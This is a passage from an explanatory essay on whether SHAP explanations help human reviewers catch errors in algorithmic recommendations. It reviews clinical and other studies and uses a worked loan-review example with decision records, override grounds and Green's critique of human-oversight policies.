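Earlier work with British general practitioners also found little effect. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of QCancer, a model that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. Its estimates changed doctors' inclination to refer a patient 26% of the time but reversed their decision only 3% of the time. In a follow-up study, adding a chart of the features' weights did not increase trust in the model or use of its advice.

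### Explanations of wrong advice

An experiment can measure over-reliance only if some of the advice it gives is wrong. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, included wrong advice when they tested 23 health professionals with a tool that recommends whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. The participants judged five invented patients with the tool's score alone, then five with the score, a bar chart of SHAP values and a plot of earlier patients' scores and outcomes.

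In each half, the tool wrongly recommended sending one patient home. It assesses only the severity of COVID-19, but these two patients needed admission because of their cancer treatment. One had recently had chemotherapy.

SHAP is badly suited to revealing mistakes caused by missing information. It divides the score among the model's inputs, so a fact the model never received can't have a bar in the chart. A reviewer who studies the chart instead of the patient's notes could become less likely to notice what is missing.

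The explanations didn't significantly change satisfaction, trust or understanding. Wysocki and colleagues report that they reduced automation bias and helped with ambiguous cases, but also that a sizeable group of participants showed confirmation bias and relied on the model even more. It is hard to say which effect is larger because each half of the study had only one wrong recommendation, for a different patient each time, and the explanations always came in the second half.

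*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of antidepressants in which explanations of incorrect predictions made clinicians' treatment choices worse.

In their own experiment, nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated the age of a foetus from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation highlighted parts of the image and showed similar parts of earlier images, rather than giving SHAP values.

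The model's estimates reduced the clinicians' average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations reduced it further to 14.3 days, but this second drop could be due to chance, or to practice, since the explanations always came last. Individual results varied widely. One clinician's error fell by 7.1 days with the explanations, while another's rose by 4.6.

Nicolson and colleagues also measured whether people relied on the model at the right times. They counted reliance as appropriate if someone moved towards the model's estimate when it was more accurate than their own first estimate, or didn't move towards it when it was less accurate. Reliance was appropriate for 66% of images without explanations and 69% with them. This difference could also be due to chance.

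This measure comes closer to the two override rates than weight of advice does, but it can count an improvement as over-reliance. For example, if the true age is 100 days and the clinician first says 95 while the model says 107, a move to 101 counts as over-reliance even though it is more accurate. Nicolson and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is of behaviour, not of the result.

### What people understand from a chart

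SHAP rarely improves decisions, possibly because people misread it. Rago and colleagues tested 94 members of the public and 69 medical students with explanations of QCancer's predictions. They compared SHAP charts with a simpler method called Occlusion-1, which resets one feature at a time to a healthy baseline and records how much the predicted risk changes. Some participants saw the Occlusion-1 results as a chart and others saw them as text.

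The example is a 65-year-old heavy smoker with difficulty swallowing and a predicted risk of 31.9%. According to the text version, difficulty swallowing increased the risk by 30.8 percentage points. Because the features interact, the six listed effects add up to about 108 points, more than three times the risk they are meant to explain. But each number matches the change in predicted risk that re-scoring would produce.

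Most participants could pick out the most important feature, with 72% of the public and 86% of the students doing so correctly in at least three out of four cases. They did much worse when Rago and colleagues asked them which of four descriptions explained what the percentages meant. The results imply that a typical member of the public recognised the right description of SHAP about 32% of the time and a typical student about 24%, compared with 25% for guessing.

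One wrong answer for SHAP was that a percentage is how much the risk would change if the feature returned to its baseline. A loan reviewer who believed this would subtract the late payment's 25 points from the score and wrongly uphold the refusal.

Participants didn't reliably understand Occlusion-1 better than SHAP, though the students recognised its description more often than guessing would predict. Participants felt they understood Occlusion-1 better, particularly as text. On a scale from 0 to 10, the public rated their understanding at 5.6 for SHAP charts, 5.5 for Occlusion-1 charts and 6.6 for Occlusion-1 text, so for them the use of text seems to have mattered more than the explanation method. The students rated both forms of Occlusion-1 at 6.7 to 6.8 and SHAP charts at 6.2, but only the difference between the text and the SHAP charts was statistically significant.

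The experiment didn't include SHAP explanations written as text, so it can't show whether text would have helped SHAP as much. It also suggests two possible reasons why clinicians in the blood-product study found SHAP values most persuasive when an interpretation was added. They may have responded to the interpretation's medical content or simply to having the numbers put into words.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether people understand an AI less well when its explanations are less accurate. They showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, with a region highlighted to resemble the output of an attribution method. The researchers made the highlights themselves to control how much of the highlighted region covered the part of the curve that determined its class. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants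 predicted the AI's answer for 20 new curves.

Participants correctly predicted an average of 69% of the answers when the highlighting was fully correct, 62.5% when it was 85% correct, 54% when it was 70% correct and 52.5% when it was 55% correct. Guessing gives 50%, so the highlighting was almost useless at 70% correctness. The drop in correct predictions between fully correct and 85% correct highlighting was too uncertain to count as a real difference.

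Participants' sense of understanding fell much less. In the two least accurate conditions, 40% and 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the fully correct condition. A reviewer's feeling of understanding an explanation is therefore a poor check on its accuracy.

Even with fully correct highlighting, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the answers, and only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule the AI used. The study used simulated highlighting on curves, so its percentages don't translate into acceptable error rates for SHAP, and it didn't ask anyone to override the AI. But it suggests that making attributions more exact will help only some readers.

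### Liking SHAP and using it

Professionals usually say they like SHAP. In the interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular health professionals praised its bars, colours and quick overview, though one said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports written by a language model from SHAP values increased their trust in a model that detects abnormal heartbeats, and nine would have been comfortable using it as a diagnostic aid. Neither result shows whether the explanations helped anyone catch an error.

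Reviewers like SHAP explanations partly because they agree with them. The cardiovascular professionals often remarked that SHAP matched their clinical experience. One was pleased to see NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, ranked as the most relevant feature, because that was the obvious guess. Comparing an explanation with experience is a sensible way to spot a bizarre model, but a reviewer who judges explanations this way will also accept a familiar reason that is false. For example, a late payment and high debt are the most ordinary reasons for refusing a loan, so the chart looks just as convincing when the late payment is another customer's.

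People may also want to know how uncertain a prediction is, which SHAP doesn't show. Of the 23 health professionals in the study by Wysocki and colleagues, 20 wanted to know which features contributed to a recommendation, and 22 wanted to know how uncertain it was.

Outside experiments, many people don't look at the explanations regularly. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* describes a hospital scheduling system that 148 of 156 nurses had adopted by its third month. Only 82 regularly used its SHAP explanations. Those who used them more were more satisfied, and average ratings of transparency rose from 2.6 to 4.3, apparently out of 5. But the hospital introduced the explanations together with the rest of the system, and the time needed to prepare a schedule fell from 32 hours to 6. Nurses also chose whether to look at the explanations. The higher satisfaction could come from the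 better system, or satisfied nurses could have been more curious about it.

### Overriding faulty scores without an explanation

The best field evidence on overrides comes from a study of a tool that showed no SHAP values. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate.

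A technical fault made the tool miscalculate some inputs, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. The researchers later worked out what the score should have been. Staff were less likely to follow the displayed score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

Reviewers can therefore make useful overrides without an explanation. The staff had the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they had reasons to doubt a score that didn't fit. The study can't show whether SHAP would have helped them further or distracted them. It also concerns scores calculated from faulty data, as the loan applicant's would be if the late payment isn't hers. Reviewers may find it harder to catch a bad prediction made from correct data.

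### Why the results differ

Studies disagree partly because the advice was right more often in some than in others. Suppose a persuasive explanation makes a reviewer half as likely to override any recommendation, so that the reviewer overrides 30% of the wrong ones instead of 60%, and 5% of the right ones instead of 10%. Whether the explanation appears to help depends on what share of the recommendations in the experiment were wrong.

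| Recommendations that are right | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 88.5% | 91.8% |
| 80% | 84% | 82% |
| 50% | 75% | 62.5% |

If an explanation makes reviewers follow the model more without teaching them when it is wrong, one experiment would show that it improved decisions and another that it did harm. In the ultrasound study, the model's average error was 9.4 days and the clinicians' was 23.5, so almost anything that made them follow the model more would have helped. A test made up mostly of wrong recommendations would be biased towards finding harm.

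Jesus and colleagues got different results depending on whether they compared explanations with the score alone or with the data alone. A lender that already shows its reviewers a score needs the first comparison, to learn the effect of adding SHAP, while one still deciding whether to use a model needs the second, where reviewers had no model.

Averages from small groups can also hide who benefits. Nothing Nicolson and colleagues knew about the clinicians beforehand, including their experience, predicted whose estimates would improve with explanations. Clinicians who afterwards called the explanations helpful did tend to improve, but Nicolson and colleagues cite an earlier study of prescribing that found no relation between people's opinions of an explanation and its influence on them. Their own study had only ten participants, too few to overturn that result.

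The most important difference is probably whether reviewers had anything to check the explanation against. The hotline staff had the caller's account, and the professionals in the COVID-19 study had the patient's notes. Many of the reviewers in Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' study had the feature values but knew little about the field. SHAP gives the late payment 25 points whether it belongs to the applicant or to someone else with the same name. The loan reviewer can use the chart to decide which entry to check, but needs the credit file to find out whose payment it was.

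## Reviewing, overriding and recording a decision

Finding out whose late payment it was is one step in a longer review. For the loan application, a careful review runs like this:

1. The reviewer reads the application and the credit file, and records a provisional decision before the software shows the score.
2. The software shows the score of 50, the recommendation to refuse and the SHAP chart.
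3. The reviewer checks the most important entries against their sources. For the late payment, this means comparing the name, address and date of birth on the credit file with those on the application.
4. The reviewer looks for relevant facts that the model never received, such as a guarantor's letter.
5. The reviewer checks whether the training data contain enough applicants like this one.
6. If an entry is wrong, the reviewer corrects it, runs the model again and repeats step 5 for the corrected application.
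7. The reviewer decides.
8. The reviewer writes down a reason that someone else could verify.

In step 3, the reviewer should start with the entries whose correction would change the decision, which for this applicant means the late payment.

If a review like this takes 20 minutes, a lender can't review every application this way. It could reserve these reviews for applications where a single realistic correction would reverse the recommendation. The reviews should include some recommended approvals, because an applicant who benefits from a mistake has little reason to report it.

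### Grounds for an override

A reviewer can have good reason to depart from the recommendation if an input is wrong, the model lacks a relevant fact, or the model is unsuited to the case. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes several ways to intervene in a running system, including changing its inputs, overwriting its decision and passing the case to someone else. The appropriate intervention depends on the reviewer's reason for departing from the recommendation.

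| Ground | Loan example | What the reviewer does | How much SHAP helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | The late payment is another customer's | Corrects the entry and re-scores | Somewhat: it points to influential entries |
| Relevant fact outside the model | A guarantor will cover the loan | Decides against the recommendation | Hardly at all |
| Model unsuited to the case | The applicant has just arrived from abroad, and the training data contain no one with so short a credit history | Decides without the score or passes the case on | Hardly at all |

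SHAP can direct a reviewer away from a mistake in the inputs. Suppose the credit file of another applicant with high debt omits a real late payment. The model gives her 15 points instead of the correct 50 and recommends approval. If she is compared with an applicant who has no marks, her late-payment entry gets an attribution of zero, so the chart has no bar for the one entry that is wrong.

When a reviewer has information that the model didn't use, a list of the model's inputs is more useful than their attributions because it helps the reviewer avoid counting the same fact twice. Suppose an applicant whose only mark against her is high debt scores 15. A reviewer who refuses her "because her debt is high" is counting the debt twice, since the model has already added 10 points for it. If she has a guarantor, the reviewer can give that fact its full weight because it isn't on the list.

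If the software flags the application as unlike the training data, there may be nothing to correct and re-score. The reviewer then has to judge the application from the file, or send it to someone who knows that kind of applicant.

### A surprising attribution

A reviewer may also want to override a recommendation because a bar in the chart looks absurd, but an odd attribution can have many causes. The entry may be wrong, the reference group may be unusual, or the software may have sampled too few coalitions. The model may also have learned something false, or something true that the reviewer doesn't know, as with the 24-year-old credit file that counted against an applicant in the simulated data.

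Suppose a reviewer sees 100 cases, and the model's recommendation is wrong in 20 of them. At least one attribution looks surprising in 8 of the 20 wrong cases and in 12 of the 80 right ones. Surprise is a useful sign of error because it is more than twice as common when the model is wrong. But if the reviewer overrides all 20 surprising cases, they correct 8 mistakes and make 12 new ones, reducing the number of correct decisions from 80 to 76.

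If the reviewer investigates those 20 cases, confirms a fault in 6 of the 8 wrong ones with no false alarms, and overrides only those 6, the number of correct decisions rises to 86. With two possible decisions, overriding every surprising case without investigating improves accuracy only if more than half of those cases are wrong.

### The decision record

Suppose the reviewer finds that the date of birth on the credit file doesn't match the application, and the credit bureau confirms that a clerk attached another customer's late payment. A full record of the decision would contain the entries below. The version numbers, times and case counts are invented.

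| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs and sources | High debt = 1 (bank statements); late payment = 1 (credit bureau file); short employment = 1 (application form) |
| Model version | Risk model 3.2 |
| Output and threshold | 50 points; refusal at 20 or more; recommendation: refuse |
| Reference data | One applicant with none of the three marks, who scores 5 |
| Explainer and settings | Version 1.4; fixed reference; points scale; all 8 coalitions, so no random seed |
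| All attributions | Base value 5; high debt 20; late payment 25; short employment 0 |
| Text and chart shown | Waterfall chart; "Late payment +25, high debt +20. Recommendation: refuse." |
| Similar training cases | 310 with the original entries; 840 with the corrected entries |
| First decision | Refuse, with moderate confidence, before seeing the score |
| Correction | Late payment changed from 1 to 0; bureau's confirmation attached |
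| Second output | 15 points; recommendation: approve; base value 5, high debt 10, others 0 |
| Final decision | Approve, overriding the original recommendation |
| Reason for override | Wrong input: "The late payment belongs to a customer with the same name and a different date of birth. Without it, the score is 15." |
| Times | 10:02 file opened; 10:07 first decision; 10:08 output shown; 10:21 mismatch found; 14:40 bureau confirms; 14:43 re-scored; 14:46 final decision |

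The software must add the correction to the record without overwriting the original entry. If it replaced the 1 with a 0, the record would contain a score of 15, a recommendation to approve and an approval. Nobody could tell that the model had first recommended refusal or that a reviewer had caught a mistake.

The record needs both sets of attributions for a similar reason. Debt's attribution falls from 20 to 10 after the correction, although her debt has not changed, because its half of the 20-point joint term disappears with the late payment. Someone who found only one chart could misunderstand the other half of the file.

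Lenders should also store the exact words shown on the screen. A program can recalculate the numbers later, but a language model may word the same explanation differently the next time. The record in this example also contains another customer's information, so the lender should keep only what it needs to prove the error and limit who can see it.

The fraud-review study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues is a template for the reviewer's part of the record. For each review, their system logged information about the reviewer, the decision, the reviewer's confidence, timestamps, the case's features, the model's prediction and the version of SHAP the reviewer saw.

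### What an auditor can reconstruct

With this record and a working copy of the model, an auditor can rerun the original entries and get an output of 50, then run the corrected ones and get 15. The auditor can also recalculate the attributions, check the bureau's confirmation, and see that the reviewer changed the decision after the bureau replied.

The record doesn't show whether the reviewer relied on the SHAP chart. One reviewer might have checked the late payment because it had the longest bar. Another might check the date of birth on every credit file, and a third might have recognised the other customer's address. All three could leave the same entries and times in the record.

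Asking the reviewer doesn't settle how much a SHAP explanation influenced a decision. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites evidence that algorithms change how judges and other people decide without their noticing. A reviewer who writes "I considered the SHAP explanation" may sincerely misjudge how much it influenced them.

To learn whether the chart changes reviewers' decisions, the lender has to withhold it from a random selection of reviews and compare how often reviewers override right and wrong recommendations with and without it. This is one reason to record which version of the screen each reviewer saw. The comparison measures the chart's average effect over many reviews, but it can't show what influenced the decision about one applicant.

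### CredWise, an auditable design

*CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a research prototype for credit decisions that saves much of the technical half of such a record. The prototype stores the model, data preparation, probability adjustment, SHAP explainer and cutoff separately, and reloads them to check that they reproduce the same outputs. It also separates model evidence, which includes predictions and SHAP values, from lending policy passages and loan database statistics, each of which has its own category. A reviewer can therefore tell whether a statement comes from the model or from the policy.

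Tiwari tested the full package of evidence on one applicant. The model gave her a default probability of 0.90. Calibration, which adjusts predicted probabilities to bring them closer to the default rates in past data, lowered it to 0.61. This was still far above the cutoff of 0.23, so the system predicted default. The package contained both probabilities, four features that raised her risk and three that lowered it, two policy passages and four background figures.

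The test confirmed that the required fields were present and valid. Tiwari tested the other parts of the software separately, and the system sent 43 of 45 sample requests to the right component. No reviewers took part, so the study provides no evidence that CredWise helps anyone notice an error or make a better decision. Tiwari calls CredWise an academic prototype and doesn't claim it is ready for use in lending.

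A lender that copied the package would have to add to it. The package gives only seven attributions for a model with 18 features, so an auditor couldn't check that the attributions add up to the output. The record would also have to specify whether the SHAP values explain the probability of 0.90, the calibrated probability of 0.61 or an output on some other scale. The package covers only the evidence for the reviewer, so the lender would also need fields for what the reviewer decided, when and why.

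### Remedies for over-reliance

Making reviewers decide before they see the score is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick judgments and pushes people to think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

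In one design, participants decided before seeing the AI's advice and could then revise their answer. In another, they had to click to see the advice, and in the third, they waited 30 seconds for it. Other participants saw the advice immediately with an ordinary explanation that the researchers intended to be comparable to SHAP output, and some worked without AI.

| Result for the high-carbohydrate ingredient | No AI | Ordinary explanation | Forcing designs |
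|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs clearly reduced over-reliance when people chose the ingredient. When the researchers also counted the replacement, over-reliance was 26% with forcing and 30% without, a difference that could be due to chance. On the questions the AI got wrong, people with forcing still did much worse than people who had no AI.

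Overall accuracy didn't improve. The averages imply that when the AI was right, participants found the ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without, although this estimate is rough. They seem to have rejected some good advice along with the bad. A lender would have to decide whether catching more wrongful refusals is worth some more mistakes elsewhere.

The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a delay. The share of fully correct answers to questions the AI got wrong rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding mental work, and from 3% to 6% among the others. The smaller increase could be due to chance.

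Newer results are less encouraging. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists gave their own assessment before seeing an AI's, but still moved about halfway towards the AI's on average, and further under time pressure. Moving halfway is sensible if the advice is good, but the study shows that recording a first opinion doesn't stop advice from influencing the final one. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant trial in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

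*AI Watchdog* also cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task alone. This suggests changing the loan screen to show the relevant page of the credit file next to the bar for the late payment. The reviewer could then compare the dates of birth in seconds.

Another approach is to explain what the reviewer can add to the model's information. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), people estimated sale prices with help from an AI. With SHAP alone, their estimates tended to stay closer to the AI's. Adding an explanation of complementary information (information that could improve on one party's judgment) led to significantly smaller errors than SHAP alone. The result concerns prices, so a lender would still have to test the approach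 on approvals and refusals.

Bad advice misleads experienced reviewers less often than inexperienced ones, but it still often misleads them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the AI, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

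A reviewer who has seen only correct recommendations has had no practice in rejecting one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training that includes cases where the system is known to be wrong. It also recommends that organisations that measure how quickly people work ensure that overriding the system does not harm their careers. Green warns that training reduces over-reliance but does not eliminate it.

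Paperwork can also push reviewers towards accepting a recommendation. If a lender requires a written reason for every override but none for agreeing, agreeing is quicker. The lender could ask for a short reason in both cases, such as which entries the reviewer checked. Green says researchers still need to evaluate measures such as written justifications and a supervisor's approval.

### Monitoring overrides and outcomes

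A useful report breaks overrides down by reason, reviewer and direction (refusal to approval or approval to refusal), because an override rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer has good judgment. It also has to compare each final decision with the original recommendation. Otherwise, when a reviewer corrects an input and the application is then approved, the approval looks like agreement with the model.

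The direction of an override matters because discretion can harm people as well as protect them. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often detained defendants whom the algorithm had recommended releasing. Judges also often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score. He recommends that agencies check overrides for racial disparities and keep checking after launch, since the way people use an algorithm can change over time.

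To find out whether overrides improve decisions, the lender needs to know what happened afterwards. For half of the possible combinations, it never will.

| Recommendation | Final decision | Does the lender see whether she repays? |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Yes |
| Refuse | Approve | Yes |
| Approve | Refuse | No |
| Refuse | Refuse | No |

The lender can therefore evaluate a reviewer's generous overrides but not the strict ones. Even the generous overrides may not show how the other applicants the model recommended refusing would have done. Suppose the model recommends refusing 200 people, reviewers approve 20 of them, and 18 of those repay. The other 180 might have repaid at a much lower rate, because the reviewers presumably picked the 20 with the best evidence in their favour.

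CredWise shows how many mistaken refusals a lender could miss. Tiwari trained and tested its model on Lending Club loans that had ended in repayment or default. In the 2018 test data, the model predicted that 22,091 borrowers would default, but 16,342 of them (74%) repaid. We know this only because Lending Club had lent them the money. A lender that used the model to refuse them would have lost those repayments without finding out. The data also contain no applicants whom Lending Club refused, so we can't tell from them how well the model scores such people.

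Other fields have related problems. If a bank blocks a payment, it may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent. If doctors treat a patient because a model predicts a dangerous infection, and the infection never develops, either the treatment prevented it or the prediction was wrong.

A lender can recover some of the missing information by approving a small random sample of applicants it would otherwise refuse, and accepting the losses. It can also have a second reviewer decide the same cases without seeing the first reviewer's answer, though both may make the same mistake. Overrides for wrong inputs are much easier to check, because the lender doesn't have to wait years for a loan to end. The credit bureau can confirm, for example, whose late payment it was. The lender can also mix past or invented applications with known errors into the reviewers' work and count how many of the errors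 they catch.

Monitoring the explanations alone isn't enough to detect a change in the applicants. In CredWise, the overall SHAP ranking of features was almost identical in 2017 and 2018, with a correlation of 0.996, even though by 2018 the share of their credit limits that borrowers were using had shifted considerably from the training data.

### Whether human oversight excuses faulty systems

Green's main objection to human oversight is that it can make a bad system look acceptable. He examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, proposals and guidance. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, when mostly they can't. People often follow bad advice and override good advice,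 and explanations can increase their trust in incorrect recommendations.

He concludes from this that an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will check it, and then blame that person when something goes wrong. In his example, Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial-recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigation, although the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators made mistakes, but they hadn't chosen to buy the system.

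Green also finds a contradiction in the reasons for oversight. Organisations adopt algorithms because they expect better predictions than their staff can make, then ask the same staff to detect the algorithms' mistakes. He thinks an organisation should improve or stop using a system that needs frequent overrides to be safe. Better reviewers wouldn't make a system with an unjust purpose acceptable, because the system would then carry out that purpose more accurately.

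Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence from experiments that people can oversee it as planned, and that the public or an elected body approve the justification before the algorithm is used. He doesn't propose removing people from decisions. Green writes about governments, though he notes much of his analysis also applies elsewhere. A private lender has no elected body to approve its model, but it could test reviewers before launch and give the results to someone independent of the team that built the system.

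Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reply that the evidence is mixed, since operators have sometimes caught automated systems' errors. They also point to designs that divide the work differently, including one where the system produces a set of answers with a chosen minimum probability of containing the correct one. If the set has only one answer, the system decides alone; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. This improved accuracy on some tasks, but for a loan, a set containing both "approve" and "refuse" would show the reviewer only that the system could not narrow the decision to one answer.

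They argue more broadly that oversight works under four conditions, which an organisation can try to meet. The loan reviewer must have the power to approve the application, enough knowledge to recognise the error and decide what to do about it, enough control over their own attention and actions, and a genuine intention to prevent harm. SHAP can contribute only to the reviewer's knowledge. It can't help a reviewer who lacks the authority to approve the loan or the time to open the credit file.

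These conditions also answer part of Green's complaint about blame. Sterz and colleagues hold that someone with the necessary power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for the result. An organisation that withholds these from a reviewer therefore has a weak case for blaming that person. But a list of conditions isn't evidence that any particular lender meets them, so Green's demand for tests before a system goes into use still applies. Staff at the child-welfare hotline did catch faulty scores, which shows that some organisations could pass such tests.

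Even successful overrides can hide a fault. Suppose reviewers override 30 decisions in a month because the credit bureau confused people with the same name. The lender can cite these corrections as proof that its oversight works, but less careful reviewers may have missed the same error in other applications. If the lender reads the override reasons together, it will find the common cause and can stop using name matches until the bureau also checks dates of birth.
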